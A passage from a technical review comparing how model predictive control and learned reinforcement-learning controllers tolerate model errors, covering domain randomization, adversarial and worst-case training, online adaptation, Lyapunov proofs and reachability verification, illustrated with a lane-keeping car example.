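Replanning alone doesn't make MPC more tolerant than a learned policy. In the lane-keeping example from the second section, an MPC controller that minimises x² on the nominal model x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) always plans u = −x, because that puts the car in the middle at the next step. The learned policy with gain k = 1 issues the same commands, so it tolerates the same deviations. Any difference in practice must come from something else, such as the model, the objective, the constraints or the training conditions.

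The usual argument for MPC is that it handles constraints well. In the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) point out that an engineer can write a speed limit directly into the optimisation, whereas policies trained to respect limits often become too cautious or still break them. But the guarantee that MPC will respect a limit applies to its model of the plant, and not necessarily to the plant itself.

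With a cost of x² + 2u², the best gain for the car is 0.5. Suppose the controller must also keep the predicted position within 1 metre. With weak steering (b = 0.7) and a steady push (d = 0.4), the car drifts to 1.14 metres and stays there. The constraint never takes effect, because at every step the model predicts that the next command will bring the car back to 0.57 metres.

*Robust* MPC handles this by planning for a whole set of possible errors. If the controller requires the next position to stay within 1 metre for every b between 0.7 and 1 and every push up to 0.4, it steers harder as the car nears the limit. Starting from the middle, the car then comes to rest at exactly 1 metre, which meets the requirement. However, the controller is overly cautious whenever the real errors are smaller than the assumed ones. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) suggests that learning may do better than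 such a conservative design if the uncertainty has a structure that can be learned, such as a wind that always rises in the afternoon.

MPC is also easier to correct. If engineers find that the car's steering responds one step late, they can add the delay to the model, and the replanned commands return the car to the middle in two steps. A frozen policy would need retraining. Reiter and colleagues add that a policy's behaviour outside its training conditions is hard to predict, while a physical model may remain valid there.

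The case for learning is that a policy can be trained before deployment in a detailed simulator, under thousands of combinations of load, friction and delay. It then needs only a quick pass through a neural network at each step. MPC has to finish its optimisation before the next command is due, which forces engineers to use a simpler model. In *ControlHarbor*, all 14 attempts at a form of MPC that simulates many possible plans ran out of time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the optimiser may also favour actions that exploit errors in the model. Learned policies exploit simulator errors too, so this counts against MPC only when its model is worse than the simulator.

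Published comparisons fit this picture but are inconclusive. Reiter and colleagues list 17 of them, from power systems to greenhouses, five with real-world experiments. MPC did better in most of those with a known model, reducing cost by less than 4% in two studies and by 16% in a third. Learning reportedly did better where the model was poor, for instance in an ocean turbine and an energy system with several fuels. However, these studies didn't include robust MPC, so they compared learning, which can allow for model error, with a form of MPC that ignores it.

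*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) compares how a learned policy and an MPC controller handle pushes on a simulated four-rotor aircraft that changes shape, with sensor readings delayed by 20 milliseconds. The policy fully recovered from pushes far larger than any in its training, which is evidence that a learned policy can work beyond its training range. But the comparison was uneven, because the policy was free to move as it had learned, while the MPC controller had the harder task of returning to a fixed descent at half a metre per second after a push.

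### What the comparisons isolate

Very few of these experiments vary only the control method. In *ControlHarbor*, the objective differs too. SAC with domain randomization maximises the average reward across the randomized robots, so it can do badly on a few of them. The designed controllers have to pass under every change separately, and the language models had access to the list of changes and the pass mark while they worked. A policy trained for the worst of those changes might pass, and a design tuned for average reward might fail.

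*Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) shows how much the objective alone can matter. It compares two MPC controllers on a simulated humanoid under the same scripted sideways and twisting pushes. A learning algorithm tuned the parameters of one, including its cost weights. The tuned controller put less weight on placing the swinging foot precisely and more on gentle motor commands, and it settled sooner after the pushes, with less effort. Both controllers use MPC, so the improvement can't come from replacing MPC with a learned policy.

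Tuning effort is harder to equalise, and few papers report how long the losing controller was tuned. Wei and colleagues asked language models for a controller that would make a humanoid run fast. Two of ten attempts succeeded within the hour when the models started from an empty program, and seven of nine succeeded when they started from a controller that had already passed a slower test. The extra round of work changed the outcome more than most of the differences between methods in this section.

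A fair comparison would give learned and conventional controllers the same simulator, the same range of deviations to prepare for, the same requirement and a similar budget. Banuş and colleagues come closest on the simulator, since all three of their controllers use the same robot, noise model and disturbances. The controllers still differ in their inputs, their training and what each may adjust, and the researchers say that they compare complete systems and don't isolate the effect of the method.

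### Common faults in robustness tests

Papers often control only one of two kinds of random variation. Repeating the test runs shows how reliable one trained policy is, while repeating the training shows whether the algorithm regularly produces reliable policies. Some papers repeat the training too few times. Gu and colleagues used three training runs for single robots and five for teams. Banuş and colleagues also used three, and at a leftward jump of 4 metres per second, their layered policies' survival rates had a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points. Averaging over 60 conditions smooths out this variation, but someone who deploys a single policy may get one that performs worse than the average.

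A test can also have too few runs. In 42 of the 115 failed attempts in *ControlHarbor*, the controller had reached the pass mark in its last rehearsal, which had five runs. Five successes in a row show only that the failure probability is below 45%, at 95% confidence. Forty runs give a better estimate, but a controller that passes despite failing four of them could still have a true failure rate of up to about 21%.

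The main physics tests in *ControlHarbor* change the torso, friction, motors or gravity separately. These four changes can occur in 15 combinations, but the tests cover only the four with a single change. A controller can pass under each change alone and still fail when they are combined, as the lane-keeping car showed. Neither the learned nor the designed controllers passed the hardest humanoid task, which includes pushes, physics changes, noise and delay.

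Gu and colleagues score most of their tests by reward, which doesn't show how often a robot fell. A badly chosen score can even reward falling. Glossop averaged the reward over the number of steps each run lasted, up to 250. Suppose one controller drops the pole after 10 steps with an average penalty of 2 per step, and another balances it for all 250 steps, slightly off centre, with an average penalty of 3. The controller that dropped the pole gets the better score. In her tests, SAC likewise scored higher than other methods under strong forces because it failed sooner. Measuring survival can also hide failures. In the four-legged tests, a robot that stays on its feet counts as a success even if it never resumes walking.

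**Neither test included a change that nobody had anticipated**, such as a leg that drags or a load that hangs off one side. The programs in *ControlHarbor* faced the same listed changes in the final test as in development, and only the random starting conditions and noise were held back until the final test. The layered walking policy faced larger jumps than in training, but only in the same six directions.

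## Can training make a controller tolerate more?

Training can widen the range of deviations a controller tolerates, mostly by exposing the policy to those deviations in the simulator. Engineers can train for the best average result over many simulators, train for the best result in the worst simulator of a set, or train a policy that estimates the deviation while it runs and adjusts to it. All three help with the deviations the engineer thought of, but can make the controller worse at handling others.

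### Domain randomization

Domain randomization maximises the average return over a probability distribution p of parameter values:

maximise over π:  E[ J(π, δ) ], with δ drawn from p

J(π, δ) is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with parameters δ. One round of training goes like this:

1. The program draws parameters for a batch of simulators, for example masses between 90% and 110% of nominal.
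2. It runs the current policy in each one, usually holding the parameters constant for the whole run.
3. It estimates how a small change in the network's weights would alter the return in each simulator, and averages these estimates.
4. It changes the weights in the direction that raises the average, then draws new parameters.

In the basic version, the policy doesn't receive the parameter values, so training has to find one rule that works reasonably well for all of them.

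Drawing new parameters at each training update can produce a better controller than reusing a fixed set. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, trained linear controllers to balance a pole on a cart, with pole lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. One method drew eight new lengths at each of 10,000 updates, and the other kept the same eight throughout. Over 1,000 repetitions, the fresh draws gave a lower average cost and more consistent controllers, but training took 40.5 seconds instead of 33.1. The result is consistent with the simulation optimisation bias described in the second section, because a controller trained on only eight lengths partly fits those particular lengths.

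Nguyen-Le and Matni also prove that their method finds a nearly optimal controller, but the proof requires the systems to be almost identical. The numbers that describe any two of them may differ by at most about 1/50,000, and by far less when the systems are hard to control. Their experiment uses a much wider range of pole lengths, so the proof doesn't cover it.

The lane-keeping car shows how averaging over training runs affects a policy. Suppose some training runs have one step of steering delay and the rest have none. For each share of delayed runs, the table gives the gain with the lowest average cost, where cost is the total squared distance from the middle as a multiple of x(0)². The last column shows how each gain performs with the earlier weak steering (b = 0.7) and steady push (d = 0.4), which were absent from training.

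| Training | Best gain k | Cost without delay | Cost with delay | Resting error in wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1.00 | 1.00 | unlimited | 0.57 |
| Delay in 5% of runs | 0.76 | 1.06 | 3.50 | 0.75 |
| Delay in 50% of runs | 0.54 | 1.27 | 2.44 | 1.06 (fails) |
| Worst of the two cases | 0.47 | 1.39 | 2.39 | 1.22 (fails) |

Including a small share of delayed runs in training removes most of the danger and raises the nominal cost by 6%. Larger shares raise that cost further for smaller gains. Policies trained with these larger shares also let the car leave its lane in a wind that the nominal policy tolerated, because the training never included wind.

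### Randomization in experiments

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, present a platform for training robots and test parameter randomization on a simulated four-rotor drone that balances a pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed parameters and another with the mass, inertia and rotor response times each scaled independently by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, with new factors drawn every ten episodes. In 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters, the fixed-parameter policy earned a reward of 440 ± 176 and the randomized one earned 643 ± 232.

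With that many episodes, the difference between these two policies is not due to chance in testing. It's less clear whether retraining would reproduce it, because the paper reports no repeated training for this test. The test drew its parameters from around the nominal values, as training did, so it provides little evidence about larger deviations. It also measured reward, not falls. During training, the randomized policy earned slightly less than the fixed one (398 against 428), as expected when the task keeps changing.

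Randomization can also stop a policy from learning at all. A common remedy is a *curriculum*, which starts with nominal parameters and gradually widens the range. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, tried this on a pole that hangs from a cart and must be swung upright. They randomized four parameters by up to 10%, with and without a curriculum that took 500 episodes to reach the full range. They ran each policy 100 times in simulation at several levels of disturbance.

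| Training | Average reward, undisturbed | Reached upright, undisturbed | Reached upright, severe disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization with curriculum | −1,329 | 100 | 88 |
| Randomization without curriculum | −915 | 0 | 0 |
| No randomization | −1,341 | 100 | 82 |

The policy trained without a curriculum failed even when nothing disturbed it. It had never learned the task, so its score of 0 under severe disturbance doesn't measure robustness, and the gap between 88 and 0 isn't strong evidence for the curriculum. Each row comes from a single trained policy, and another training run might have gone better. Comparing 88 with 82 is more useful, but a gap of six in 100 runs could easily be chance. The severe disturbance combined sensor and command noise with a parameter change that the paper lists as 0.10%. Unless that is a misprint for 10%, the experiment barely tested parameter deviations.

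Oddly, the policy with the best score in the reward column is the only one of the three that never got the pole upright, so an engineer choosing by reward would have picked it. A hanging pole loses about 10 points per step, or about 7,000 over a full run, so this policy's runs probably ended early, perhaps because the cart ran off its track.

In another comparison, Xu and Tran randomized every physical parameter by up to 10% and again report 88 successes with a curriculum, none without one, and 83 with no randomization. The row with no successes lists an average time to reach the upright position, so one of those two entries must be wrong.

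They then tried their policies on a real cart and pole. Only one swing-up policy worked. It came from a third setup, which used a curriculum and randomized only three motor parameters, by 5%. It usually took 15 to 40 seconds to bring the pole up and hand over to a separate balancing policy. One of the failed policies, trained with every parameter randomized, swung the pole for 200 seconds without getting it upright. This suggests that a narrow, well-chosen range can work better than a wide one. But the researchers never trained the successful setup without its curriculum or without its randomization, so either could explain its success. The balancing policy had transferred without randomization because the model was already accurate enough for that task.

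### How wide should the range be?

If the randomization range is too narrow, it leaves out the real plant, and if it's too wide, the policy gives up performance to handle plants that don't exist. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some theory on this for linear plants. In its setup, an engineer estimates an unknown plant's parameters from N experiments. The engineer can treat the estimate as exact, minimise the average cost over all plants that fit the data, or minimise the worst-case cost over those plants. The range of plausible plants shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the amount of randomization follows from the data.

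One of their examples shows the danger of trusting the estimate. A plant multiplies its error by 1.05 at every step unless the controller acts. The engineer estimates 1.01 and designs a controller for that value, with a heavy penalty on control effort. The controller subtracts 0.0424 times the error at each step, which would stabilize the estimated plant, but the real plant's error still grows by a factor of 1.0076 per step. A design that minimizes either the average or the worst-case total penalty over a range including 1.05 avoids this, because an unstable plant has an infinite total penalty, which makes the average infinite too.

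With plenty of data, the extra control cost caused by imperfect knowledge falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data. The theory gives each direction of parameter error a number that combines its uncertainty with its effect on the cost. For randomization, the extra cost depends on the sum of these numbers, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The bound for worst-case design instead multiplies the largest number by the number of parameters. If the numbers are 4, 1 and 1, the sum is 6 and the worst-case bound is 12. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that this gap reflects a real difference in performance, not just a weakness of their proof.

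With little data, worst-case design has the advantage on many plants because it needs fewer experiments to stabilise them reliably. In simulations of a plant with three state variables, randomization also needed fewer experiments than trusting the estimate. The paper does not prove this second advantage, and its proof for randomization requires more data than its proof for trusting the estimate. These results all assume that the real plant has the same form as the model. For example, if a car model omits a steering delay, no range of its parameters includes the real car.

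### Training for the worst case

Worst-case training maximises the lowest return over a set U of parameter values, known as the *uncertainty set*:

maximise over π:  min J(π, δ), with δ in U

This can reverse the ranking of two policies. The table gives returns in three conditions, along with how often each condition occurs.

| | Share of runs | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.80 | 100 | 80 |
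| Heavy load | 0.15 | 90 | 78 |
| Heavy load and wind | 0.05 | 20 | 70 |
| Average return | | 94.5 | 79.2 |
| Worst return | | 20 | 70 |

A has the better average and B the better worst case. For the average to favour B, the combination of load and wind would have to occur in more than 27% of runs, or A's return under that combination would have to fall below −286. The size of the penalty therefore matters a great deal in domain randomization. In Fujinami and colleagues' linear problem, instability carries an infinite penalty, so even rare instability makes the average penalty infinite. Neural networks usually train on bounded rewards, so a policy can fail in a rare condition and still have the best average.

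Robust Markov decision processes put the minimum inside every step. Write V(s) for the best return that the policy can guarantee from state s. If the errors at different states and actions are independent of each other, V satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over T of E[ V(s′) ] }

where T ranges over the transition probabilities allowed for that state and action. Suppose a car gets round a bend safely with probability 0.9, but this number could be wrong by 0.1 either way. Its nominal chance of surviving two bends is 0.81, and the chance it can count on is 0.64. The policy then plans for the lower number, even if an unlucky value at one bend makes an unlucky value at the next physically impossible.

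For a complicated plant, nobody can compute that minimum exactly, so researchers train a second policy, the *adversary*, to look for it. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), one of the methods from the legged-robot tests in the third section, the adversary pushes on the plant. RARL trains the controller for several episodes with the adversary fixed, then trains the adversary with the controller fixed, and repeats.

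Adversarial training can fail if the adversary is too strong. Suppose the lane-keeping car has a limit of 1 metre and the adversary can push it by 1.2 metres in either direction at every step. Because the push comes after the steering command, the adversary can always push the car out of its lane. Every policy then violates the requirement, so the controller can't learn from a violation count. A milder form of this problem occurs when the adversary learns faster than the controller.

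Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, weaken the adversary's incentive to use brute force. They divide the total cost by the total squared force:

ratio = (discounted sum of costs) / (discounted sum of squared forces)

The controller is trained to lower this ratio and the adversary to raise it. If the adversary doubles all its forces, the denominator quadruples, so the ratio rises only if the cost more than quadruples. The adversary therefore does better by timing its forces well than by making them as large as possible. At each training step, both policies act, the simulator advances, and the program updates both policies from a random batch of stored experience.

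They tested the method on a cart that balances two linked poles, training each method 20 times. After training, they replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force. At a force of 4, the poles fell in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the five main rival methods. At a force of 6, just beyond the adversary's limit of 5, the poles fell in 78% of episodes, compared with at least 87% for the rivals.

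Some of these large differences may come from better learning in general. Even with no force applied, the new method's cost was about 30 times lower than that of a policy trained only on the undisturbed plant. That policy was trained for exactly these conditions and should have done well, so its poor score suggests that it hadn't finished learning after 100,000 steps. If so, the test partly compares a trained policy with a half-trained one. Training with random pushes also helped a good deal, though less than training with the regulated adversary.

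On an easier task with a single pole, ordinary training did work, and the picture changed.

| Training | Cost, undisturbed | Cost with a force of 6 | Cost, worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Randomized masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Unregulated adversary (RARL) | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Regulated adversary | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

On average, the regulated adversary tripled the nominal cost and didn't improve performance under a sideways force. Randomizing the masses helped when the masses were wrong, but it nearly doubled the cost under the sideways force, which the training had left out. The lane-keeping table shows the same kind of trade-off. But scores varied a lot between training runs, and Lee and Lee found no statistically significant difference between their method and the best rival on any of these measures. They also say that the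 ratio provides no formal guarantee, because it measures the harm done by one particular adversary and a stronger one may exist.

### Training on the requirement itself

A controller can have a higher average or worst-case return than another and still violate its requirement. Suppose the reward for the lane-keeping car is −x² per step. A car that drives 0.9 metres off centre for 20 steps stays in its lane, and its return is −16.2. A car that drives exactly in the middle except for one step at 1.1 metres leaves its lane, which violates the requirement, but its return is −1.21. Both kinds of training favour the second car. Likewise, in the example with policies A and B, the worst return of 70 doesn't show whether B met its requirement.

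One alternative is to use the STL robustness value ρ as the return. Standard learning algorithms expect a reward at every step, whereas ρ depends on the whole trajectory. For a requirement of the form "always", the program can keep track of the lowest margin so far, m(t), and give the reward

r(t) = m(t) − m(t−1)

In the CarRun drive from the third section, the margins are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The rewards are −0.3 and −0.1, which add up to −0.4, the change from the first margin to the final value of 0.1. The policy needs m(t) as an extra input because the reward depends on it. If the requirement is to stop within three seconds, the policy also needs a clock as an input.

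This makes learning harder. After one bad moment, the car gains nothing by driving well unless it would otherwise do even worse. A common remedy replaces the minimum with a smooth formula to which every step contributes:

−(1/β) · ln( e^(−β·m₁) + … + e^(−β·mₙ) )

With β = 10, the three margins give 0.067 instead of 0.1. The smooth value never exceeds the true minimum, so a positive result still proves that the drive met the requirement. But the smooth value can be too low by as much as ln(n)/β, where n is the number of margins. Over 1,000 steps that is 0.69, enough to make a safe drive look like a violation. A larger β reduces the error but brings back the original problem.

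The engineer still has to decide how to combine results from different deviations. An average of ρ can hide violations, just as an average return can. If nine drives have a value of 0.5 and one has −0.2, the average is 0.43, which is positive even though one drive in ten fails. Giving each run a reward of 1 for meeting the requirement and 0 otherwise avoids this, because the average is then the probability of success. But this reward can't guide training until some run succeeds.

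Training also does not penalise bad behaviour that the requirement leaves out. For example, suppose a controller is trained for the highest worst-case value of ρ over two cases: the car with one step of delay, starting 0.8 metres off centre, and the car in the wind with weak steering, starting in the middle. Every gain k from about 0.72 to 1 achieves the highest score, 0.2, so training can choose any of them. At k = 1, the delayed car stays in its lane but weaves 0.8 metres to each side forever, which passengers would not tolerate.

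It usually makes sense to keep the ordinary reward and treat the requirement as a constraint. The training program maximises J(π) − λ·(violation rate), raising the weight λ while violations are too frequent and lowering it when they are rare. This favours policies that drive well among those that mostly meet the requirement. The result still depends on the parameters used in training, and a policy with a low violation rate across the whole range may still always fail in a small part of it.

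### Estimating the deviation while running

A single fixed rule has to compromise between plants. A policy given the car's steering strength b could choose the right gain for it. *Online adaptation* tries to infer such parameters from the plant's behaviour. Its most explicit form is *system identification*, which fits a model's parameters to measurements.

The lane-keeping car moves according to x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + d. With a gain of 0.5 and no adaptation, weak steering (b = 0.7) and a steady push (d = 0.4) carry it out of its lane on the fifth step. Now suppose the controller adapts. The car starts in the middle and the controller gives no command, so the first movement of 0.4 metres must come from the push. The next command is −0.2, and the car moves 0.26 metres. The command therefore removed 0.14 metres, so b = 0.14/0.2 = 0.7. After two steps, the controller has both values and can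 steer the car straight back to the middle.

Measurement noise makes this much harder. If each position reading has a typical error of 5 centimetres, the estimate of b after two steps has a typical error of about 0.6, which is too large to be useful. The error falls to about 0.3 after three steps and about 0.2 after four, but by then the car is 0.94 metres from the middle of the lane and one step from leaving it.

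In this case, though, the controller only needs to estimate the push, which is the more urgent quantity. The push shows up in the first movement with an error of only about 7 centimetres. If the controller subtracts 0.4 from every later command and continues to assume normal steering, the car settles at 0.34 metres.

Some deviations produce the same measurements, so the controller can't tell them apart. Suppose the car has come to rest at 1.14 metres with a constant command of −0.57. A steering strength of 0.7 with a push of 0.4 fits these measurements, as does a strength of 1.4 with a push of 0.8. If the controller now raises its gain to 1.5, the car with weak steering settles at 0.38 metres, but the car with strong steering swings out of control. The controller could distinguish the two by deliberately varying the steering, but this would disturb a car that is already off course.

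**Inference from recent history** leaves the estimation to the network. The policy receives its last several observations and commands, not just the current observation, and trains under domain randomization. A heavy car responds differently from a light one, so the network can learn to tell them apart and adjust its commands. In a common variant, the designer trains one network to compress the history into a few numbers that match the true parameters, which are available in simulation. The weights stay fixed at deployment, so adapting takes no longer than an ordinary decision.

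Using a network to estimate conditions from recent measurements has the same limits as randomization. If the network was trained only on masses within 10% of nominal, its estimate for a car that is 50% too heavy could be anything. A longer history averages out more noise, but after a sudden change it contains mostly old data. If the wind starts abruptly, a ten-step history takes ten steps to fill with measurements taken in the wind, while the car in the example is out of its lane after five.

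Meta-learning instead looks for weights that further training can adapt quickly. Cao, Shen and Quan (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, write the aim as

minimise over Θ:  E[ L_ξ(Θ_ξ^K) ]

Θ stands for the starting weights, ξ for the parameters of one plant, and Θ_ξ^K for the weights after K training updates on that plant. L_ξ is the training loss after these updates. It should be as low as possible, so Θ doesn't have to work well on any plant before the updates.

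The training uses an algorithm called Reptile, which draws several plants, trains a copy of the starting weights on each for K updates, and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the average of the results. Suppose the lane-keeping car starts with a gain of 1. Training moves one copy to 1.43, the best gain for b = 0.7, and another to 0.77, the best gain for b = 1.3. The average of the two is 1.10, so moving halfway gives a new starting gain of 1.05.

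Cao and colleagues apply meta-learning to three networks at once. One is the controller, and another computes a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like number that must keep falling for the plant to settle at its target. The third predicts how fast that number changes, so the method needs no explicit model of the plant. They tested it on a pendulum, a car model and a small drone in simulation. When the drone's mass was raised to 1.5 times its nominal value, the meta-learned controller reached the target, while one trained by the same approach without meta-learning diverged. This comparison alone doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed, because the meta-learned networks had also trained on many different plants beforehand.

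All of these methods must notice a change, adjust and recover before the violation occurs. This is hardest for meta-learning, because its updates need data from the changed plant, and the old controller has to keep that plant safe in the meantime. The pendulums in Turchetta and colleagues' experiment usually fell within about a second, which leaves little time for retraining. A heating controller has days to learn that a floor warms slowly, if the family accepts a few cold mornings, and battery wear develops even more slowly. Online adaptation therefore suits lasting, gradual deviations, while a sudden gust requires a policy that already tolerates it.

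### Changing a policy after training

An engineer can continue training an existing policy on the deviations that a falsification search finds, alternating search and training until the search finds no more.

With the lane-keeping car, this process might start from the nominal gain of 1. The first search finds the failure under a delay with slightly strong steering. Retraining with a delay in half of the runs gives a gain of 0.54, but the next search finds that the car now leaves its lane in wind it previously tolerated. A gain of 0.7 fixes that, but a third search finds that delay, weak steering and wind together still push the car to 1.004 metres. At a gain of 0.75, the car passes in all of these cases, and its nominal cost is 7% above the minimum. Randomizing the delay in half of the runs produced a policy that had a higher nominal cost and failed in the wind, so the choice of cases mattered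 more here than the amount of variation. In a real plant with many parameters, no policy may be able to pass every case.

A simpler approach is to leave the network unchanged and alter its commands. Halving every command of the policy with k = 1 turns it into a policy with k = 0.5, which tolerates the delay but fails in the wind. Smoothing the commands adds more lag. If the steering moves only halfway from its previous value to the new command at each step, the k = 1 car with the delay still swings from side to side without ever settling.

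Smoothing can still be essential for the hardware. Xu and Tran's first swing-up policy, trained without it, worked in simulation. On the real cart, it swung the motor voltage by almost 16 volts within 0.02 seconds and broke a plastic wheel in less than two seconds. Their later policies used a filter that moves the voltage a thirtieth of the way to the commanded value every 0.01 seconds. Xu and Tran also included the filter in the training simulator so that the policies could learn to work with its lag.

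## What can be guaranteed, and what can protect the system while it runs?

Tests check one case at a time, and training improves a policy only on the cases it samples. A proof can cover every value in a stated range, including values nobody simulated. Engineers can also add a safeguard that takes over from the policy during operation. Proofs and most safeguards rely on a model of the plant, so a wrong model can undermine them as well as the policy.

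### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* V, the energy-like number mentioned in the previous section, is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the plant must settle at the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write this condition as

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

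where g(x) is the next state under the policy and κ is a number between 0 and 1. The condition concerns a single step from each state, so nobody has to simulate long runs.

For the lane-keeping car with a gain of 1, the distance from the middle, |x|, can serve as V. The next position is (1 − b)·x, so for any steering strength b between 0.7 and 1.3, at most 30% of the distance remains after each step. The same V therefore works for the whole range of b, even if b changes from step to step. In general, a proof for a range of parameters must show that the inequality holds at every state for the worst value in the range.

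A car in a steady wind never settles in the middle, so the proof must instead show that it stays within a region. In Li and colleagues' version, a disturbance can increase V by at most ν at each step. If ν/κ ≤ ρ, a plant that starts with V ≤ ρ never leaves that region. With κ = 0.7 and a wind that pushes the car at most 0.4 metres per step, ν/κ = 0.57. This is below ρ = 1, which corresponds to the whole lane, so a car that starts anywhere in the lane stays in it, however the wind varies within that limit.

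This proof assumes that the car's next position depends only on its current position, b and the push. With one step of steering delay, the next position also depends on the previous position, so the proof no longer applies. In the second section, a car with this delay left its lane at b = 1.05, well inside the range of b that the proof covers.

With a gain of 0.5 and normal steering, a different function, x² − xy + y²/2, where y is the previous position, works despite the delay. It halves at every step, even though the car sometimes moves farther from the middle. Such functions are hard to find by hand for a complicated plant, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as V.

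A trained V is only a candidate because, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, training checks the conditions at a finite number of states, and the network may violate them in between. A separate program has to verify the conditions over the whole region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes this verification as the main difficulty with neural Lyapunov functions.

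α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues present, works on boxes of states. For each box, it computes a linear function guaranteed to lie below the quantity that must stay positive. If the function's lowest value in the box is positive, so is the quantity throughout the box. Otherwise, the program splits the box and checks the pieces, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. A bounded disturbance adds further dimensions to the box.

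### Reachable sets

A *reachable set* contains every state the plant could be in after a given number of steps. If none of the sets up to some step contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe through that step. Computing the exact set is usually impossible for a neural network controlling a nonlinear plant, so programs compute a larger set that certainly contains it. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, point out that an overlap between this larger set and the unsafe states doesn't show that the plant is unsafe, because the calculation may have been too coarse.

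For example, suppose the lane-keeping car starts within 0.8 metres of the middle, with a gain of 1, normal steering and no wind. The car returns to the middle in one step. A crude program records only that the position and the command each lie between −0.8 and 0.8. It adds the two ranges and calculates that the car could be 1.6 metres from the middle, because it ignores the fact that the command is always the opposite of the position.

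Splitting the range reduces the error. For positions between 0.4 and 0.8, the command lies between −0.8 and −0.4, so the sum lies within 0.4 metres of the middle. Keeping the formula u = −x throughout the calculation removes the error. CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues' program, uses both methods. It starts with simple boxes, carries linear formulas from step to step where the boxes are too coarse, and splits the states or the network's units where this should help most.

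An engineer can include an uncertain parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, which suits a constant deviation such as a heavy load. The engineer can instead let the parameter take any value in its range at every step, as in the dynamic model from the first section.

Another method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, treats the disturbance as an opponent. According to Manganaris and colleagues, it computes the states from which the controller can avoid danger whatever the opponent does. The traditional version computes these states on a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger plants, but the approximation must itself be verified before it can count as a proof.

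### How large a system can current tools verify?

Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools on 12 benchmark problems from a 2025 competition, with two to twelve state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. The requirement holds in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six. The largest of these six are a cruise-control problem and an attitude-control problem, each with six state variables, which took half a second and 3.5 seconds respectively. A navigation problem with only four variables took more than 14 minutes.

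None of the tools solved a quadrotor problem with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with four, so the number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. CLIPPER computed reachable sets for an aeroplane with 12 variables in 14.6 seconds, but the system in that problem does not meet its requirement, so no proof was possible.

Network size is also a limit. Akinwande and colleagues say that current tools can't yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems. Uncertain parameters make this harder because each one adds a variable, so a six-variable problem with four uncertain parameters becomes a ten-variable one. The comparison also used plant models that advance in fixed time steps, so its proofs don't cover what happens between steps.

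Simplifying the plant makes verification easier but changes what the proof covers. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), tools must verify Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies to that network. To extend the proof to the original equations, an engineer would need to bound the approximation error and could then treat it as a disturbance.

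Statistical bounds from violation-free tests require no model, but they cover only the conditions the tests sampled. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) extends such a bound to a changed plant, but the bound loosens with every step. If the change makes no transition more than 1% more likely, the bound on the violation probability is multiplied by 2.7 over 100 steps and by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

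### Training with a disk margin

When a linear model describes the plant well enough, engineers can make the proof part of training. Junnarkar and colleagues do this for the disk margin, which covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Each round has three steps:

1. A reinforcement learning update changes the controller's weights to increase the reward.
2. The program looks for a quadratic Lyapunov function that works for every change of gain and phase within the required disk. This is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably.
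3. If the program finds such a function, it keeps the new controller. Otherwise it moves the weights to a nearby controller that it can certify.

In the experiment, the required disk allowed the gain to vary between 0.70 and 1.43 times its nominal value, or the phase to vary by 20 degrees. At two cycles per second, 20 degrees corresponds to a delay of 28 milliseconds.

The proof needs a linear model of the plant, although it can also cover nonlinear parts that satisfy certain inequalities. The network can't contain bias terms, the constant offsets that most networks add at each layer, because these could move the point where the plant settles. Its activation functions must also have slopes between 0 and 1, as tanh and ReLU do.

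Junnarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, with 16 activation functions and two memory variables, on a simulated cart that carries a flexible rod. They trained each kind of controller three times.

| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Average reward (maximum 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained neural networks | No | about 3,000 |
| Neural network with margin | Yes | about 2,250 |
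| Linear controller with margin | Yes | about 1,500 |

The guarantee reduced the reward by a quarter. But among controllers with the same guarantee, the neural network got 50% more reward than the linear one. That makes a good case for neural networks where regulations already require stability margins, as in aviation.

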